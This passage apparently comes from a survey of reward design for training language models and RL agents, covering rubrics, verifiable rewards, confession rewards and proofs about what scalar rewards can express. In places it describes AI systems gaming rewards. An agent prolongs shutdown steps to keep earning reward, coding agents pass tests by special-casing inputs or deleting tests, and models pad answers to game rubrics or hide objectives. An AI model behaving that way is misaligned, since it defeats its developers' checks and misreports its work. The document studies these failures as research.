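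Marklund and colleagues also imagine an agent whose users want it to shut down. If the learned reward function rewards steps toward shutdown, the agent may get the most reward by staying on and taking such steps indefinitely.

The proof of disaster covers only the three-state world, although its authors expect the problem to be common. The problem requires a rewarding goal that the agent can't revisit often and an intermediate state where it can linger. An agent that works for days and earns reward along the way has plenty of chances to linger, unlike a chatbot that writes one answer and gets one score.

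### Verifiable rewards

For a math problem with a known answer or a programming task with tests, a short program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The Chinese company DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that such checks are effective for tasks that are easy to verify. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, reports in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that it uses verifiable rewards to train its model to use tools.

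DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and trains it on the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If 4 answers out of 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so the difference is +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

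Verifiable rewards keep all five assumptions and are a plain example of the standard form. Flattery doesn't affect the score a program gives, but the program rewards only what it checks. If a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when verifiable rewards teach a model to make claims it can't support, and gives a way to check a reward for this before training. Its experiments used small open models on a synthetic task, a coding task and grade-school math, so the result may not carry over to larger models or open-ended work.

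Training on checkable tasks also transfers poorly to other kinds of task. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared automatic checkers and a reward model as ways to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model. On benchmarks with checkable answers, the model improved about equally with both, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. On open-ended tasks, the runs that used checkers scored far below those that used the reward model.

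### Rubrics and written principles

A rubric is a checklist for marking an answer. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write one for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, usually working from a reference answer. A second language model, the judge, decides whether an answer satisfies each item. In the simplest version, the reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the weight of all the items:

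$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies item $j$ and 0 if not. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls to avoid 0.9.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies the rubric to three invented answers. One is thorough, one recommends the full 780 without a warning, and one recommends 150 and says nothing else.

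| Item | Weight | Thorough | Overdose | Terse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains why a partial dose comes first | 0.7 | No | No | No |
| Shows the working, then the safer dose | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | No | No | No |
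| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total | 5.3 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The thorough answer scores 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81. The overdose answer scores 0.32, almost as much as the terse but safe answer at 0.36. A lenient judge might give the overdose answer credit for its working, raising its score to 2.4 / 5.3 = 0.45, above the safe answer. The weighted sum combines the rubric's seven criteria into one number before the model learns from them, so points on other criteria can make up for a safety failure, as with the driving rewards. A rubric with a single checkable item is a verifiable reward.

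Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, with several versions of this reward. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave an overall mark from 1 to 10, without using the formula. In one comparison on 1,000 held-out medical prompts, the model scored 35.9 percent after training this way, 31.7 percent after training on a mark based on a reference answer alone, and 23.9 percent after training on a judge's mark without a rubric or reference answer. Dropping the pitfall items made no difference, possibly because it is hard to predict which mistakes a model will make.

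Other designs add more terms to the sum. The reward for research agents in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is a weighted sum of a rubric score (weight 0.5) and scores for format (0.2), citations (0.2) and using the search tools (0.1).

Models learn to game rubrics too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that rubric training raised a model's coverage of the required content in research answers from 51.8 to 62.9. The model had learned to include everything a rubric might reward, and one judge model preferred its answers to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs. But even among those preferred answers, at most 1 percent passed a check for redundancy, compared with 35 to 42 percent for the untrained model.

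A rubric that applies to every prompt amounts to a set of written principles. Anthropic popularized this approach in 2022 as constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers against a principle and its choices train a reward model. Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct. The list did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, because general criteria miss what a particular question needs.

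For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek now has the model under training judge its own answers, guided by rubrics, instead of using a reward model that only outputs a number. Reinforcement learning improves the model's judging along with its answers, so the reward function no longer stays fixed while the agent learns. The reward also comes less clearly from outside the agent, although the judge still marks what the agent produced. DeepSeek reports very robust scoring, but a model that marks its own work may still overlook the mistakes it is prone to make.

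DeepSeek's final model also learned from all these rewards only indirectly. The company trained more than ten specialist models, for math, coding and other domains, then trained the final model to match their word probabilities on its own answers.

### Rewards for single reasoning steps

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. A process reward model scores each step of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives one version, in which the reward for a step is the logarithm of the estimated probability $q$ that the step is correct, given the steps before it:

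$$r_t = \log q(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_{1:t})$$

A three-step solution with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 earns rewards of −0.11, −0.11 and −0.69, for a total of −0.90. These rewards identify the third step as the weak one, whereas a single reward for the final answer would have penalized all three equally. Because no step can earn more than zero, this version also favors short solutions. Two steps at 0.8 earn −0.45 in total, which is higher than the −0.53 earned by five steps at 0.9.

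Labels for training such a model are expensive if people write them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists cheaper sources, such as a stronger model's judgment or Monte Carlo estimates, made by finishing the solution many times from a given step and counting how often the answer is right. The paper's own method learns to judge steps only from whether final answers are correct.

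Experts disagree about whether rewarding steps is safer than rewarding final answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates step rewards harder to game, citing the theorem that some shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged. That theorem covers only shaping rewards whose effects cancel out over a whole run. The logarithmic reward above is not one of these, since it favors short solutions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a process reward model may reward steps that merely look plausible, so that the language model learns to sound correct. The warning seems sounder as a general rule.

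Step rewards fit the standard form because they supply a number at every step. They call into question only its assumption that the agent's thinking doesn't affect the reward. If written reasoning counts as thinking, a reward for that reasoning depends on the agent's thinking. But a model's written reasoning can differ from its actual computation, and the reward model scores only the writing. Some safety researchers also propose approving individual steps as a safeguard.

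### Written feedback in place of a number

A judge may write "redundant but correct" about one answer and "compact but full of typos" about another, and give both a score of 0.8. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, use this example to argue for training on the comments themselves. They put each comment in front of its prompt and train the model to produce the answer that received the comment. A user can then put a favorable comment in front of a new prompt, and the model writes the kind of answer that gets such comments. In a further stage, the model answers prompts that have favorable comments in front of them, receives new comments on its answers, and trains on those.

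They tried this with Qwen2.5-7B and had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write the comments. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 27.0 to 38.7 percent, compared with 38.4 percent for GRPO using scores from the same judge. The model learned what the comments meant, since its accuracy on one benchmark was 68.5 percent when given a favorable comment and 17.1 percent when given a damning one.

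The method can create an unwanted feedback loop. When the favorable comments praised brevity, the model wrote shorter answers, which earned more of the same praise, and the answers kept shrinking until the researchers removed such comments.

The method also still relied on numbers. The researchers used correctness to choose the first training examples and GPT-5-nano's scores to pick out the favorable comments. They also show that, in theory, asking for an answer that would receive a certain comment is the same as maximizing the log probability of that comment, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. This log probability is again a single-number reward, and a model could raise it by misleading the critic.

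In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues use feedback such as error messages to find which part of an answer was wrong. The model writes a program, receives the error message, and then computes how likely it would be to write each piece of the program now that it has seen the message. If a piece of code had a probability of 0.8 before and 0.2 after, its signal is ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. Pieces whose probability barely changes get a signal near zero. Qwen3-8B solved 48.8 percent of a set of competitive programming problems with this method and 41.2 percent with GRPO.

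Most users want a good first answer without having to write a critique. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that rewarding a model for both its first answer and its revision after a critique did little to improve the first answer. They therefore trained the model either to make its first answers resemble its revisions or to predict the critique. Both methods beat GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition math and creative writing. How strongly the model is trained to imitate a revision still depends on a numerical weight. If a quarter of first answers are right, a correct revision gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

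With written feedback, the reward no longer has to be a single number. A sentence can tell the model what to fix, and the gains in programming suggest that this is useful. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models may learn to follow even incorrect critiques. The feedback in these experiments is still about the answer, as a numerical reward is, but it gives more information.

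### A separate reward for honest reports

OpenAI has tried giving a model a second reward for confessing honestly. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model writes its main answer and then a separate confession about what it did, and the reward for the confession's honesty does not depend on how well the model did the task. Suppose a coding agent passes the tests by writing code that handles only the test inputs. It keeps its task reward of 1 whatever it confesses, and it earns the honesty reward only if it admits the trick. With a single combined score, it might have lost the task reward by admitting this. The method reportedly missed few cases of misbehavior.

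Training a model to confess could in principle change its ordinary behavior, because the same network produces both. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training the confessions into a small add-on to the network, which is switched off while the model does its main work. In a related experiment that the paper cites, models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more likely to admit to hidden objectives that researchers had given them.

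A confession reward gives different parts of the output different rewards instead of scoring the whole output with one number. It comes closer than the other forms to rewarding candor, but a judge still has to decide whether the confession is true. The judge can check a confession about deleted tests against the record of what the agent did. There may be no such record for a confession about motives, in which case the judge can only reward what sounds honest.

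### Who computes the reward and what it depends on

A critic in Byrnes's position could say that most of these methods change what computes the reward but not what the reward depends on. That is largely right for comparisons, automatic checks, rubrics and principles. The scorer may be a network that imitates raters, a short program, a judge model or the agent itself, but it always scores what the agent wrote or did. Developers report using these forms at scale, while the experiments by Luo and Hübotter, which changed the form of the signal, used models about 200 times smaller than DeepSeek's largest.

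Changing the scorer can also bring new evidence into the reward. A program that runs tests can check only the code, while a judge model can also read the agent's reasoning and every command it issued. If an agent writes in its reasoning that it plans to delete the tests, a judge can penalize the plan. None of the scorers described so far can assess plans that the agent doesn't write down. Only rewards computed from the network's internal activity, which Bhalla and colleagues among others have tried, would depend on such plans.

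## Proofs about what one number per step can express

Vamplew and colleagues showed that maximizing a weighted sum of speed and care never produces certain compromises between them. But a weighted sum is only one way to set a reward, and a different choice of numbers might produce those compromises. Since 2021, several groups have tried to prove what a standard reward function can and cannot express.

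These proofs start from the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 and later discussed in public with the philosopher Julia Haas, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. Sutton's idea is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if Sutton and McCarthy are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

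Nobody can prove or refute the hypothesis as Sutton worded it, because his wording doesn't define what a goal is or what it takes for a reward function to express one.

### Two meanings of "expressing a task"

Suppose a robot visits a patient every morning and evening. The patient needs exactly one pill a day, and either visit will do. The state is the time of day, and the two actions are to give a pill or to withhold it. If the robot always does the same thing at the same time of day, it has four possible policies: a pill in the morning only, in the evening only, at both visits, or at neither.

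Under one definition, a reward function expresses a task if the policy the designer wants gets the highest expected return. Almost any task can be expressed in this sense. If the designer wants the agent to give a pill only in the morning, the reward can be 0 for giving it in the morning, 0 for withholding it in the evening, and −1 for anything else. The same method works for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. It doesn't work for policies that must be random. In rock, paper, scissors, a player should choose randomly, with equal chances for each move, but no standard reward function makes this the only best policy, because if mixing the three moves gets the highest expected return, so does playing rock every time.

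However, training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy. It usually finds one of many imperfect ones, and the reward function affects which one. Skalse and Abate therefore require a reward function to rank all policies correctly. The recipe above fails this test because it ranks a robot that gives no pills above one that gives only the evening pill. The first loses 1 point a day, for the missed morning pill, while the second loses 2, even though it looks after the patient perfectly well.

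Most of the impossibility results below depend on this stricter definition, or on a related one in which several policies are acceptable. They would hardly limit a designer who knew exactly which policy was best and could count on finding it.

### A task that no standard reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through rewards. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. The paper proves that each of these three types includes tasks that no standard reward function can convey.

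Their simplest example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each state. The pill robot fits this example. In the morning, it gets reward $a$ for giving a pill and $b$ for withholding it. In the evening, it gets $c$ for giving a pill and $d$ for withholding it. Evening follows morning whatever the robot does, so every policy visits both states equally often.

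| Policy | Pills per day | Reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 1 | $a + d$ |
| Evening only | 1 | $b + c$ |
| Both | 2 | $a + c$ |
| Neither | 0 | $b + d$ |

The total rewards of the two good policies add up to $a + b + c + d$, and so do those of the two bad ones. If both good policies scored higher than both bad ones, the good pair would have the larger sum. The sums are equal, so no choice of the four numbers works. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies all the morning rewards by one constant and all the evening rewards by another, so the two sums still match.

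Abel and colleagues add that Alice cannot express the task even if she can choose the discount factor or change how actions lead from one state to the next. This follows from a standard theorem about policies. If a policy is not the best possible, changing its action in some single state makes it better there and worse nowhere. Suppose both one-pill policies score higher than both bad ones, and the morning-only policy is the best of all. If the evening-only policy is not as good as the morning-only policy in every state, some single change gives a policy that scores at least as high. But any single change to the evening-only policy gives the two-pill policy or the no-pill policy, so a bad policy scores at least as high as a good one. If the evening-only policy is as good as the morning-only policy in every state, then giving and withholding the pill are equally good at both times of day,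 and all four policies tie.

Small changes to the task can affect whether a reward function can express it. If the patient needs at least one pill and a second does no harm, a reward of 1 per pill gives the four policies scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so all three acceptable policies score above the unacceptable one. But no reward function can give the three acceptable policies the same score and the fourth a lower one.

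To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't usually want random sets of policies, so these results are weak evidence of how often a real project would run into the problem. But some inexpressible tasks are natural enough, such as telling an agent on a grid to pick any direction and always keep to it.

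Alice can at least find out whether a task is expressible. A policy's value is the reward for each action in each state, multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action there, and summed. Requiring one policy to beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a standard solver will either find suitable rewards or show that none exist. Abel and colleagues tried this on a grid containing a fire, with an agent that sometimes slipped sideways. They specified two very cautious policies as acceptable, and a simple learning algorithm soon learned one of them from the rewards the solver produced. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behavior.

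The solver needs a full description of the world and a list of acceptable policies, which is much of what a designer hopes the agent will work out. A task may also be expressible with a reward function in each of two worlds even though no single reward function expresses it in both.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences between histories, where a history is a record of everything the agent observed and did. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of either of two histories. They prove that a standard reward function can represent a goal if and only if the goal satisfies five conditions, called axioms.

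1. Completeness: of any two histories or gambles, one is better or they are equally good. This excludes the view that justice and mercy are impossible to compare, which is different from valuing them equally.

2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This excludes preferences that go in a circle.

3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate. This excludes many goals that set a limit on an average.

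4. Continuity: if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, then at some odds a gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana. This excludes absolute priorities, such as accepting no extra risk of a death for any gain in speed.

5. Temporal γ-indifference: an earlier step may shrink the difference between two possible futures, or wipe it out, but may not reverse it. This excludes the pill task, because a morning pill turns the evening pill from a good thing into a bad one.

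Independence can fail when a goal includes a limit. Suppose a courier firm wants to earn as much as it can while damaging at most one parcel a day on average. The fast route earns 10 and damages two parcels, and the slow route earns 4 and damages none. The firm prefers the slow route because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the courier works. On average, the fast route then earns 5 a day and damages one parcel, which is within the limit, while the slow route earns 2. The firm now prefers the fast route, although the coin toss added the same chance of a day without work to both options.

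The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that preferences of this kind are equivalent to maximizing the expected value of some number $u$, the utility, which here belongs to a whole history. Bowling and colleagues observe that this is already enough to define a reward of a sort. After each step $t$, the agent gets the change in utility that the step brought about:

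$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history before the step and $h \cdot t$ is the history with the step added. For a single day of the pill task, let the utility be 1 if the patient has had exactly one pill and 0 otherwise. The evening pill then earns +1 if there was no morning pill and −1 if there was. This rewards the right behavior, but in general the reward depends on the entire history, which no real agent or designer can remember in full.

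The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. It holds exactly when the utility of a history splits into a reward for the first step and a discounted utility for the rest:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

This time $t$ comes first and $h$ follows. The discount $\gamma(t)$ may vary from step to step but always lies between 0 and 1. If A and B are two possible continuations, the difference in value between them after step $t$ is $\gamma(t)$ times the difference without that step. Multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't make a positive difference negative, which the pill task would require.

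Despite the paper's title, the hypothesis is neither simply true nor simply false. A familiar objection is that people often violate these axioms, as psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave in pursuit of a goal is separate from the goal itself. This is a fair defense of the theorem, but it is less help to a developer who trains a reward model on people's choices, because the developer has only their behavior to go on.

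### Compromise, caution and being able to turn back

The axioms are hard to apply to a particular project. Skalse and Abate instead studied three kinds of task that designers might well want and proved that a reward of one number per step cannot express most tasks of each kind.

Their result on combining rewards completes the argument that Vamplew and colleagues began. If any single reward function ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards also gives that order. Anything that a weighted sum can't do is therefore beyond every other standard reward function built on the same states. (The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining the preferences of several people into those of a group.)

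Suppose an agent chooses at every step between an action that is good for speed and one that is good for care. Always choosing speed scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, always choosing care scores 0 for speed and 10 for care, and choosing each half the time scores 5 for both. A designer who judges policies by their weaker score rates these three at 0, 0 and 5. With a single reward, the half-and-half policy's return is exactly midway between the other two, so it can't be higher than both, as the designer's rating requires.

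The designer in the earlier example could still wait until a job was over and give the agent the lower of its two scores, provided the state keeps track of both. But this expresses a different goal from the one in Skalse and Abate's theorem, which is about average scores. An agent that alternates between reckless jobs and very slow ones averages 5 for speed and 5 for care, even though its lower score on every job is 0.

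By the same theorem, a single reward function cannot express the goals of reaching as many of several targets as possible, maximizing one reward once another has reached a minimum, or putting rewards in strict order of priority. The exceptions are when the extra rewards make no difference, for example because they all rank the policies alike.

Caution about risk is also a problem. Many people would rather have a sure 5 than an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this with a utility that grows more and more slowly, such as the square root, which gives the sure 5 a utility of 2.24 and the gamble an expected utility of 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot adjust the rewards so that the return becomes the square root of what it was, if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is, and the new rewards must work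 for every sequence of states and actions. The only changes to the return that a designer can make by adjusting the rewards, while keeping all sequences in the same order, are multiplying it by a positive constant and adding a constant, and neither makes an agent more cautious.

The obstacle is that rewards add up. Ignoring discounting, the first 5 points add 2.24 to the square root of the total and the next 5 add only 0.93, so the same action would have to earn different rewards depending on how much the agent had already collected. A designer worried about crashes can still set the crash penalty as high as they like, but they can't use the standard form to make the agent cautious about its total reward.

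Skalse and Abate call the third kind of task modal, because it concerns what is possible as well as what happens. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to return, but it must always have a route back. A designer who knows the building can express this easily by penalizing entry to any room with no way back. But suppose a certain door locks behind the robot in one building and stays open in another. The reward function should penalize going through the door only in the first building. A standard reward function receives the same state and action as input in both buildings, so it must give the same reward.

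This proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and whether it matters depends on how well the designer knows the world the agent will act in. Skalse and Abate think much of the value of reinforcement learning is that the designer doesn't need this knowledge. They also give a practical reason to want such tasks. A robot trained in a simulator to stay out of unsafe states may pass very close to them, which is risky if the simulator is slightly wrong. Training the robot to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves some margin for error.

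They sketch an untested way around the problem. Alongside its main task, the agent would learn how easily it could return to the start from each state, and the reward for the main task would shrink toward zero wherever returning was hard. This approach would break the fourth assumption of the standard form, since part of the reward would come from the agent's own estimates. They also admit that it arguably doesn't cover an instruction important for safety, which is never to enter a state where the agent could no longer receive feedback.

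### Strict priorities

In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences that satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity, are still equivalent to maximizing an expected utility, except that the utility is a list of numbers. The lists are in lexicographic order, which means that the first entry that differs decides which list ranks higher, as with letters when ordering words in a dictionary.

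Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend the theorem to agents that act step by step. Hausner's result doesn't determine how long the list has to be, so they looked for a simple condition under which two numbers are enough. Their condition is that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every safe plan. The agent then compares plans first by the probability of disaster and, if those probabilities are equal, by the reward it can expect if all goes well.

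A large penalty for disaster can do the same job with one number in some environments, but no finite penalty works in every possible case. Suppose one plan has a 1 percent chance of disaster and otherwise earns 1, and another has a 2 percent chance and otherwise earns 1,000. With a penalty of $P$, the safer plan is worth 0.99 − 0.01$P$ and the riskier one 980 − 0.02$P$, so the agent chooses the safer plan only if $P$ is more than 97,901. If the riskier plan could earn a million, $P$ would have to be about 98 million. A designer who knows the largest reward on offer and the smallest difference in risk can calculate a large enough penalty, and Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single number may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

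With ranked rewards, as with ordinary ones, an agent that discounts later rewards always has a best policy that involves no randomness, needs no memory and is best from every starting state. But if a goal limits an average, as the courier firm's does, the best policy may have to choose actions at random and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the axioms, since ranked rewards violate only continuity, while limits on averages can also violate independence.

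The drawback of strict priority is that no gain on a lower-ranked goal can make up for even a small loss on a higher-ranked one. Every drive carries some risk of a crash, so a car that ranks safety first will stay parked if parking is even slightly safer. Shakerinava and colleagues say that ranked rewards suit only goals that nobody would trade off, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice. They suggest ranked rewards could, for example, keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside, with everything else it does ranked lower. They propose no new training method and say that optimizing ranked rewards is still challenging.

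### What memory can repair

The simplest reply to several of these proofs is to put more into the state. If the pill robot's state includes whether the patient has already had a pill that day, the designer can give a reward of 1 for the first pill and −1 for the second. Both one-pill policies then earn 1 a day, and both bad ones earn 0. Bowling and colleagues make the same change to an example about risk. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between an action that earns 0 and one that earns 1. An agent that cares enough about a steady total should choose the opposite of what it received. To do this, it must remember the first reward. Once the state includes that reward, an ordinary reward function can produce this behavior.

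Abel and colleagues knew of this reply and deliberately kept the state fixed. Basing rewards on the whole history is difficult because there are so many possible histories. An agent that makes 30 choices between two actions has more than a billion possible sequences, and it will never try most of them. A useful memory has to record only what matters. A reward machine does this with a small set of internal states. It moves between them when certain events happen, such as the robot locking the back door, and each move has its own reward.

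Reward machines have limits too. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes them as equal in expressive power to regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers use on text, and less expressive than temporal logic, a formal language with words such as "always" and "eventually". But Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, find that reward machines and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other can't. The conclusions differ because the 2026 work compares which patterns of events each can describe, while Subramani and colleagues compare how each can rank policies. A reward machine can give graded rewards, but a temporal logic formula is only true or false of a given run.

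Even if a robot has a perfect memory, a single sum of rewards can't express a limit on an average or an absolute priority, because the averaging prevents it.

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including the standard one. Some very general ones, such as assigning any number to each complete history, cover most of the others, but the researchers suspect that no method could optimize these in general. They found none that was both clearly the most expressive and straightforward to optimize. The usual way of training reward models assumes that people's preferences fit a standard reward function. The researchers conclude that if the preferences don't fit, more comparisons will not fix the learned reward.

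Even a reward function that expresses a task perfectly may be hard to learn from. Abel and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Rewards for wins and losses express the aim of Dota 2 well enough, but OpenAI's agent learned only slowly from them. An agent may also learn a different goal from the one its reward expresses, as happened in CoinRun.

### Goals as a language

Some critics think the axioms describe the wrong kind of goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that shape the field. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025, revised 2026) compares the axioms with what living things do. It accepts Bowling's theorem but argues that organisms violate at least two of its conditions.

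Hamidi and Deacon argue that completeness fails because evolution has no single scale of success. Grass and grasshoppers both survive, each in its own niche, and neither is better. They argue that independence fails because bodies have lethal limits. An animal that needs food but must keep its risk of being eaten below a survivable limit has the same kind of goal as the courier firm, and its best policy may be to choose at random, foraging half the time. They grant that having many needs is not a problem in itself, since a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and temperature into one number, and the state can account for changes in how much each need matters.

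Their point about limits is sound, though Bowling and colleagues had already shown that such goals can break the axiom. The point about niches is less convincing as an objection to reward design. It shows that nobody can rank one species above another, but a designer only has to rank one agent's possible behaviors, for a purpose the designer has chosen.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, propose organizing all these results by treating rewards as the words of a language and preferences between policies as their meanings. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same order, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event. The theorems about inexpressible tasks then become statements about what a particular language cannot express.

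Reward shaping gives them an example of rewording a goal. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might set a smaller goal of beating yesterday's time. If only improvements count, the best plan is to get slower and faster again forever, as in Knox's grid. The remedy, which Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, is to reward the change in some fixed measure of progress. A step forward then earns 1 and a step back costs 1, so going around in circles earns nothing and the best policy stays the same. (Abel and Ho count this as preserving the meaning, although the proof they cite is about the best policy and not the whole ranking.)

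They also explain why a designer would want a language for goals instead of a list of approved behaviors. Suppose a rat knows the best route to a large cheese by way of a small blue one, and the best route by way of a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it goes down the middle and misses both small cheeses. If it combines the goals first and then plans a route, it gets all three cheeses.

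Abel and Ho's table compares goal languages by what they can express and how easily a computer can work with them. The standard reward is among the least expressive entries, but it works well with dynamic programming, the step-by-step method of computing values that much of reinforcement learning relies on. They mark ranked rewards as more expressive but not suited to that method. They suggest that researchers chose the usual rules for adding up rewards largely because these made the computation easy.

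The table doesn't cover safety, and none of the theorems could determine it. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible satisfies all five axioms, and it would be just as dangerous if a designer expressed it through a reward with memory or ranked it above every other goal. The proofs also define goals by what the agent does and what follows from it, so an honest agent and one that is honest only for fear of getting caught rank equally as long as they act alike. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does. In principle, those observations could include the agent's internal activity, and the axioms would then cover goals about what the agent is thinking, but the paper doesn't discuss that case. To learn whether a richer reward makes an agent safer, researchers have to train agents with one and see what they do.

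## Tests of rewards with several parts, priorities or a memory

Researchers have built and tested learning methods for many of the richer rewards in these proofs. The agents still learn by trial and error, but either the reward function outputs something other than a single number, or the agent keeps a record of what has happened. Most tests used small simulated worlds, so they mainly show whether an agent can learn from such a reward at all.

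### Several rewards and a limit

A vector reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective. A courier agent might receive one number for its earnings and another for the parcels it damages. It learns a separate value function for each objective and needs a rule for choosing between actions when the value functions rank them differently.

One common rule is to maximize one reward while keeping another within a limit. The courier firm described earlier allows an average of one damaged parcel a day. Its fast route earns 10 and damages two parcels, and its slow route earns 4 and damages none. A standard technique, Lagrangian relaxation, subtracts a price $\lambda$ (lambda) from the earnings for each damaged parcel and adjusts the price during training:

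$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{damage} - 1))$$

Here $\eta$ (eta) is a small step size. While the penalty per damaged parcel, $\lambda$, is below 3, the fast route is worth more, because 10 − 2$\lambda$ is greater than 4. The agent takes it and exceeds the limit, so the penalty rises. Above 3, the agent takes the slow route and the penalty falls. The penalty eventually hovers around 3, and the agent takes each route about half the time, earning 7 and damaging one parcel a day on average. At any moment the agent maximizes a weighted sum, but the designer sets only the limit, and the training procedure finds the weight.

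The designer still has to know which limits are achievable. If every route damaged at least two parcels, the penalty would keep rising and the agent would never meet the limit. If the limit is loose, the agent has no reason to be safer than it requires.

### Strict priorities and slack

A designer who ranks the rewards doesn't need a limit. Suppose a taxi firm can train a car to follow either of two policies. The weighted sum is the earnings minus the weight times the accident rate.

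| Policy | Accidents per 1,000 trips | Earnings per trip | Sum at weight 100 | Sum at weight 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.0 | 10 | −90 | −990 |
| Bold | 1.1 | 50 | −60 | −1,050 |

Under the weighted sum, the bold policy scores higher at a weight of 100 and the cautious one at 1,000, with the switch at 400. Under a lexicographic reward that puts safety first, the cautious policy ranks higher, and it still would if the bold one earned a million per trip.

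A tiny difference in safety thus overrides everything else, as it did for the car that stayed parked. In a trained agent, the difference might be only an error in the learned estimates. These estimates almost never tie exactly, so the lower-ranked rewards would hardly ever affect the agent's choices.

The usual remedy is slack, a margin within which the agent treats two options as equally safe. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 planning method for ranked rewards in which Wray and colleagues used slack. With a slack of 0.2 accidents per 1,000 trips, the agent treats both policies as equally safe, and the firm gets the bold one.

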